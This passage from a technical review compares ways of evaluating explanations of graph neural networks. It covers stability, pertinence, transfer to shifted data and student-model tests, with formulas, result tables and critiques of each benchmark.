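Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that every fidelity result state the type of removal, the output measured, the class being explained and whether the two directions of an edge count as one. They also recommend testing both edge deletion and message suppression unless the purpose of the explanation determines which to use. For example, a fraud analyst at eBay might ask whether a purchase would still look suspicious if the buyer had used a different payment token. Deleting the edge to the old token is the closer test because the question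 is about a change in the graph, though a complete test would also add an edge to the new token. An engineer who wants to know whether the GNN used the information arriving from the old token should suppress the message instead. With a GCN, the two tests could rank the same explainers differently, and both rankings could be correct.

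## Stability, transfer and usefulness as tests

Because fidelity scores depend heavily on how the evaluator alters the graph, some researchers test other properties of explanations. They run an explainer twice and compare the results, or they train a second GNN using the explanations and check whether this improves its predictions. These tests don't require known correct explanations, so they can be used on real graphs. But an explainer can do well on several of them without describing how the GNN reached its prediction.

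### Three scores from a bank's benchmark

*Measuring What Matters*, whose authors include researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, defines three scores. Stability measures whether an explainer gives the same result when it runs twice on the same input and the same GNN. Let $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ be the two lists of edge scores, each scaled to length 1. Over $N$ pairs of runs,

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1^{(k)} - \hat{s}_2^{(k)} \rVert}{2}\right)$$

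An explainer with no random component always has a stability of 1, whatever it marks. The paper describes 0 as the value for completely random explanations, but this is wrong for explainers whose scores are never negative. If an explainer gave every edge a random score between 0 and 1, two long lists of scores would still have a stability of about 0.65. The paper's recommended minimum of 0.8 is therefore less strict than it looks. Stability can also stay high when the ranking changes. If two edges score 0.55 and 0.50 in one run and 0.50 and 0.55 in the next, their order has reversed, but stability is 0.95.

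Effective Compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, so lower is better. For edges, the evaluator removes them one at a time, from highest score to lowest, until the prediction changes or 100 have been removed. For features, the evaluator replaces values one at a time with those of a typical node from another class.

Pertinence compares the same sequence of changes with random sequences. Let $K$ be the explainer's Effective Compactness, $C(k)$ the GNN's output after $k$ changes in the explainer's order, and $C_j(k)$ its output after $k$ changes in the $j$-th random order:

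$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(C(k) < C_j(k)\big)$$

If the explainer's order lowers the output more than a random order at three of four steps and ties at the fourth, its pertinence score is 0.75. Ties count as failures, so an explainer can score below 0.5 without being worse than chance. Unlike ordinary fidelity, pertinence compares the explainer with a random order, but it ignores the size of the difference. Lowering the output by 0.001 more than a random order counts as much as lowering it by 0.5 more. Pertinence also still relies on altered graphs, which introduce distribution shift.

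The team tested eight explainers on five datasets, each with a node task and an edge task, using a GCN and a graph attention network. Each explainer had to handle node and edge tasks, support classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GraphLIME and several others. The finding that simple gradient methods match or beat explainers designed for graphs therefore comes from comparisons with only two such explainers, GNNExplainer and GraphMask.

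These are the averages for node classification:

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, features | Compactness, edges | Stability, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 | 1.00 |
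| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

The paper recommends input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, as the default. It is also fast, taking 0.02 seconds per explanation in edge classification, compared with 0.73 for Integrated Gradients, 1.75 for GNNExplainer and 12.43 for GraphMask.

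GNNExplainer ranked features well but ranked edges hardly better than chance, with an edge pertinence between 0.48 and 0.60 in all four groups of tasks. GNNExplainer learns its mask by gradient descent through the GNN, so the paper's explanation that it has to rely on random perturbations, while gradient methods can use the GNN's internal weights, cannot be right as stated. A more likely reason is that its mask hardly ranks the helpful edges against each other, and pertinence depends on that order. The same weakness may also have hurt GNNExplainer in *GraphFramEx*.

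Saliency's modest result is more surprising, since it ranked first of twelve methods in *GraphFramEx*. Saliency usually takes the absolute value of the gradient, so an edge that counts strongly against the prediction ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it, even though removing the opposing edge makes the GNN more confident. Input × gradient keeps the sign. An unweighted edge normally has an input value of 1, so multiplying by the input changes nothing else, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.86 probably comes from the sign alone.

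The benchmark's published scores don't show whether rankings on planted motifs carry over to real graphs, because they are averaged over all three classification datasets: BA-Shapes, the citation network Cora and a network of 37,700 GitHub developers. Only the GNNs' accuracy is reported separately. In node classification, it was 0.81 to 0.87 on BA-Shapes, 0.76 to 0.79 on Cora and 0.86 on GitHub. The averages also give full weight to link prediction on GitHub, where accuracy was only 0.60 to 0.62. One of the two regression datasets is also artificial, and the team warns that this may be why edges seemed to matter so much in regression. The software is proprietary, which makes it harder for others to separate the results.

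### Explanations after retraining

Rerunning an explainer on one GNN shows only how much randomness the explainer adds. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) also retrained the GNN. They chose tasks where network theory describes how the classes differ, then used GNNExplainer to identify which node features the GNNs relied on.

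In the first task, a GNN had to distinguish BA graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs, from Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs, whose edges connect random pairs of nodes. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges.

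The second task used four real networks: US airports, the internet, interacting human proteins and a web of trust between users of encryption software. The researchers rewired each network in three ways and made 100 copies of each kind. The 0k copies keep only the number of nodes and edges. The 1k copies also keep every node's degree, and the 2k copies keep all of this plus how often nodes of one degree connect to nodes of another. The GNN had to classify each copy as 0k, 1k or 2k.

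GCN, graph attention network and GIN models with one to four layers all reached 100 per cent accuracy, but GNNExplainer's results varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed. On the airport graphs, for instance, GIN appeared to rely heavily on degree with one layer, but much less with more layers on the 1k and 2k copies. GIN also seemed not to use the clustering coefficient, while GCN and the attention network gave it some weight on the 2k copies.

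Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also criticise the explanations because they often did not match theory. They expected degree to matter most in the first task, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed, but the neighbours' degree and the core number often scored as high or higher. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than the variation between seeds, because a GNN could reasonably rely on the neighbours' degree. The ER and BA graphs have the same average number of edges per node, and the GNNs average over all nodes before they predict, so the plain average of the degree feature does not help tell the graphs apart. The average degree of a node's neighbours does differ, because many nodes in a BA graph are connected to hubs. In the second task, the 1k and 2k copies of a network have identical degrees, so degree alone cannot separate them.

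As in Chen and colleagues' experiment on molecules, the variation between seeds could come from the GNNs or from the explainer, and the researchers leave open which. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one trained GNN would help to separate the two. *Measuring What Matters* did this on other data and found that GNNExplainer's feature scores had a stability of 0.96 to 0.97. This is weak evidence that the variation comes mainly from the GNNs, because the stability score can miss changes in ranking.

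If the GNNs do differ, a faithful explainer should give different results for them. This variation is a problem only for someone who wants to learn what distinguishes the graphs themselves. That user would need to explain many trained GNNs and look for features that recur.

*GRAFT* (2026), which identifies the features a GNN relies on across a whole dataset, uses the Jaccard index (intersection over union) to measure how much the selected features agree between seeds. Agreement was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but only 0.11 for a graph attention network on CiteSeer. The paper's most telling comparison is with a rule that selects the most frequent features in the data and scores 1.00 because it ignores the GNN.

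### Learning from explanations on shifted data

A test that requires explanations to improve something is less likely to accidentally reward a rule that ignores the GNN. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that every graph contains a causal part $C$, which determines the label $Y$, and a spurious part $S$, which may only correlate with it. The probability $P(Y \mid C)$ stays the same wherever the data come from, while the link between $S$ and $Y$ can break. A GNN that learns to rely on $C$ should therefore cope better with unfamiliar data, so an explanation that identifies $C$ should help to train such a GNN.

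To measure this, the researchers sort a dataset by a property such as molecular weight and divide it into four parts. They train an ordinary GNN on one part and run an explainer on it. In each graph they keep the 30 per cent of nodes with the highest scores, then find the most common connected fragment. They treat every occurrence of this fragment in the positive-class graphs as the explanation.

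A second GNN then trains on the same part, with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{v}\Big(a_v \sum_{c} \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to node $v$, and $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for the others. The Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in balanced accuracy on the other parts of the dataset:

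$$\text{EGS} = \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises balanced accuracy on unfamiliar graphs from 0.60 to 0.63, the score is 5 per cent.

The experiment used two artificial datasets, with triangles and pentagons as motifs, and two sets of molecules. There were 280 combinations of dataset, part and training fold. For each, Zhang and colleagues trained four architectures in ten ways: without guidance, with the ground-truth explanation, and with the output of each of eight explainers. That makes 11,200 models. Ground-truth explanations gave these scores with a graph attention network:

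| Dataset | Property that changes | EGS over the four parts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | number of motifs | 3.1 to 10.6 |
| Triangle | size of motifs | 3.6 to 8.7 |
| Pentagon | number of motifs | 1.4 to 7.8 |
| Pentagon | size of motifs | 0.6 to 4.1 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | molecular weight | 0.5 to 5.0 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | rotatable bonds | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| MUTAG | molecular weight | 2.7 to 10.4 |
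| MUTAG | rotatable bonds | 0.0 to 4.6 |

All 32 scores are positive, which supports the premise, but each score is the largest of three gains, one for each remaining part. If guidance had no effect and the three gains varied independently around zero, the largest would still be positive seven times in eight. Guidance also lowered balanced accuracy on familiar graphs from 0.69 to 0.59 for the part of the triangle data with the best score, 10.6 per cent.

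The molecules were also easier than real ones because, as in OpenGraphXAI, the researchers removed every molecule that contradicted the answer key. They cut Fluoride-Carbonyl from 8,671 molecules to 1,946, partly to balance the classes. Even so, guiding GIN with the correct explanation made it perform worse on two of the four parts of Fluoride-Carbonyl when molecular weight changed. A negative score may therefore reflect the architecture rather than the explanation.

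None of the eight explainers matched the ground truth in the two comparisons in the main results. On MUTAG, most of them helped, but much less than the ground truth did. On the triangles, many scored exactly zero because their most frequent fragment was a path of three nodes, which occurs nearly everywhere in these graphs. The procedure then marked every node as important, the penalty vanished, and the guided GNN trained exactly like the ordinary one. Those zeros are therefore little evidence about the explainers' original scores. The search for a common fragment also discards information when applied to molecules. An explainer that correctly marked NO₂ in some molecules and another mutagenic group in others would be judged only by whichever fragment was more frequent.

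Zhang and colleagues present EGS as an alternative to fidelity, but their main results do not rank the explainers by both, so it is unclear how often the two measures disagree. Results for input × gradient suggest that they can. It is the default choice in *Measuring What Matters*, but it had negative scores on two of the four parts of MUTAG when molecular weight changed. The datasets and tasks differ, so these findings do not directly contradict each other.

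The two kinds of score should conflict when the GNN has learned a spurious cue, as with the GNN that recognises toxic molecules by a chlorine atom that does not cause the toxicity. A faithful explainer marks the chlorine, but a second GNN guided towards it will do badly on molecules where chlorine and toxicity no longer go together. The explainer then scores low on EGS even though it is right about the first GNN. An explainer that always marked the group that causes the toxicity, without examining the GNN, would score high. EGS therefore measures whether an explanation has found the reason for the label, which is useful to a chemist but does not help in checking a model for faults.

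Even as a test for causes, the transfer test depends on which shift is used. Dividing molecules by weight can show that chlorine isn't a cause only if chlorine relates to toxicity differently in heavy and light molecules. If the correlation is the same in all four parts, guidance towards chlorine will work on all of them, and chlorine will score highly even though it doesn't cause toxicity.

### Teaching a second GNN

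Another way to judge explanations is to test whether they help someone predict a model's outputs. Simulatability studies do this by comparing the predictions of people who see explanations with those of people who don't. Such studies are expensive. In text classification, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the people with neural networks, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies a similar idea to translation. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) applied the approach to graphs in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*.

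Their test trains two identical "student" GNNs with the same starting weights on the same graphs. One learns only the labels. The other also learns to reproduce the explanations. Neither receives explanations during the final test, so the second student can benefit only from what it has learned. The researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology repeated this 25 times and took the median difference in performance:

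$$\text{STS} = \mathrm{median}\big(p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The first experiment used 5,000 artificial graphs with coloured nodes. A red and yellow star marks one class, and a red and green ring marks the other. Each graph also contains a mostly blue motif unrelated to the class, which served as a deliberately wrong explanation. With 100 training graphs, the true explanations raised accuracy by 12 percentage points.

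Wrong explanations harmed the student only when they were consistent. When random scores replaced part of the true ones, the gain stayed significant up to about 40 per cent noise and then shrank towards zero without becoming a loss, presumably because the student could not learn a random pattern. When the blue motifs replaced the true explanations, the gain was significant up to 20 per cent replacement, and from 80 per cent the student did significantly worse than the one without explanations.

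A score of zero is harder to interpret, because even true explanations can produce it. With 500 training graphs instead of 100, both students reached about 98 per cent accuracy and the benefit of the true explanations disappeared. The benefit also nearly disappeared with a different kind of student, which barely learned to reproduce the explanations. Only MEGAN, a self-explainable GNN with attention, learned them well enough for the test to work. The score is therefore useful only for comparing explanations under the same settings.

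For the test on real molecules, Teufel and colleagues selected molecules from the Mutagenicity data as Tan and colleagues had done, so that a benzene ring with an NO₂ group perfectly predicts the label. They trained the students on only ten molecules. The last column shows how well the student reproduced the explanations on new molecules:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | AUROC of the student's explanations, nodes |
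|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 13 | 0.97 |
| MEGAN | 12 | 0.91 |
| GNNExplainer | 9 | 0.69 |
| Gradient | 7 | 0.84 |
| Random | 1 (not significant) | 0.50 |

The significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation, so they do not show that GNNExplainer's explanations were more useful than the gradient's. MEGAN may also have ranked high partly because the students were themselves MEGAN models.

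The second real dataset, AqSolDB, has about 10,000 molecules with measured solubility in water but no known correct explanations. MEGAN's explanations reduced the students' mean squared error by 0.23. A simple rule that marks carbon atoms as lowering solubility and oxygen and nitrogen as raising it brought no significant benefit, even though the students reproduced it almost perfectly. The rule probably didn't help because each atom's element was already part of the students' input, so an explanation has to be informative as well as learnable to score well.

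As in the test on shifted data, the students learn the true labels, not the predictions of the GNN being explained. The best explanation in the table is the ground truth, which came from a chemical rule and involved no GNN at all. But the two tests would treat the chlorine differently, because the Karlsruhe students face molecules similar to those they trained on. If chlorine still goes with toxicity there, learning to look for it helps. The expected results for three explanations of the chlorine-dependent GNN are:

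| Atoms marked | Stability | Pertinence | EGS, if the shift breaks the correlation | Gain for a student on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1 | high | zero or negative | positive |
| Toxic group, by a fixed rule | 1 | 0.5 or lower | positive | positive |
| New random scores each time | about 0.65 | 0.5 or lower | about zero | about zero |

Only pertinence ranks the faithful explanation in the first row above the unfaithful one in the second. Like fidelity, it measures how the original GNN's output changes when the input is altered.

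Training the students on the GNN's own predictions would bring the test closer to the original idea of simulatability, but that version also has weaknesses. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines studies in which a large language model replaces the human participant. The language model can often predict the answer from prior knowledge of the task, so the explanation makes little difference. If the researchers hide the class names to prevent this, an explanation can score well just by revealing the label. A student GNN that starts from random weights has no such prior knowledge, but the Karlsruhe students with 500 training graphs did not need the explanations either.

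Studies with people have produced mixed results. In a visual question answering study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, cited by Teufel and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve people's predictions of a model's answers. Participants in Tilli and Vu's scene-graph studies only chose the explanation they preferred, so it is unknown whether those explanations would have helped them predict the GNN's next answer.
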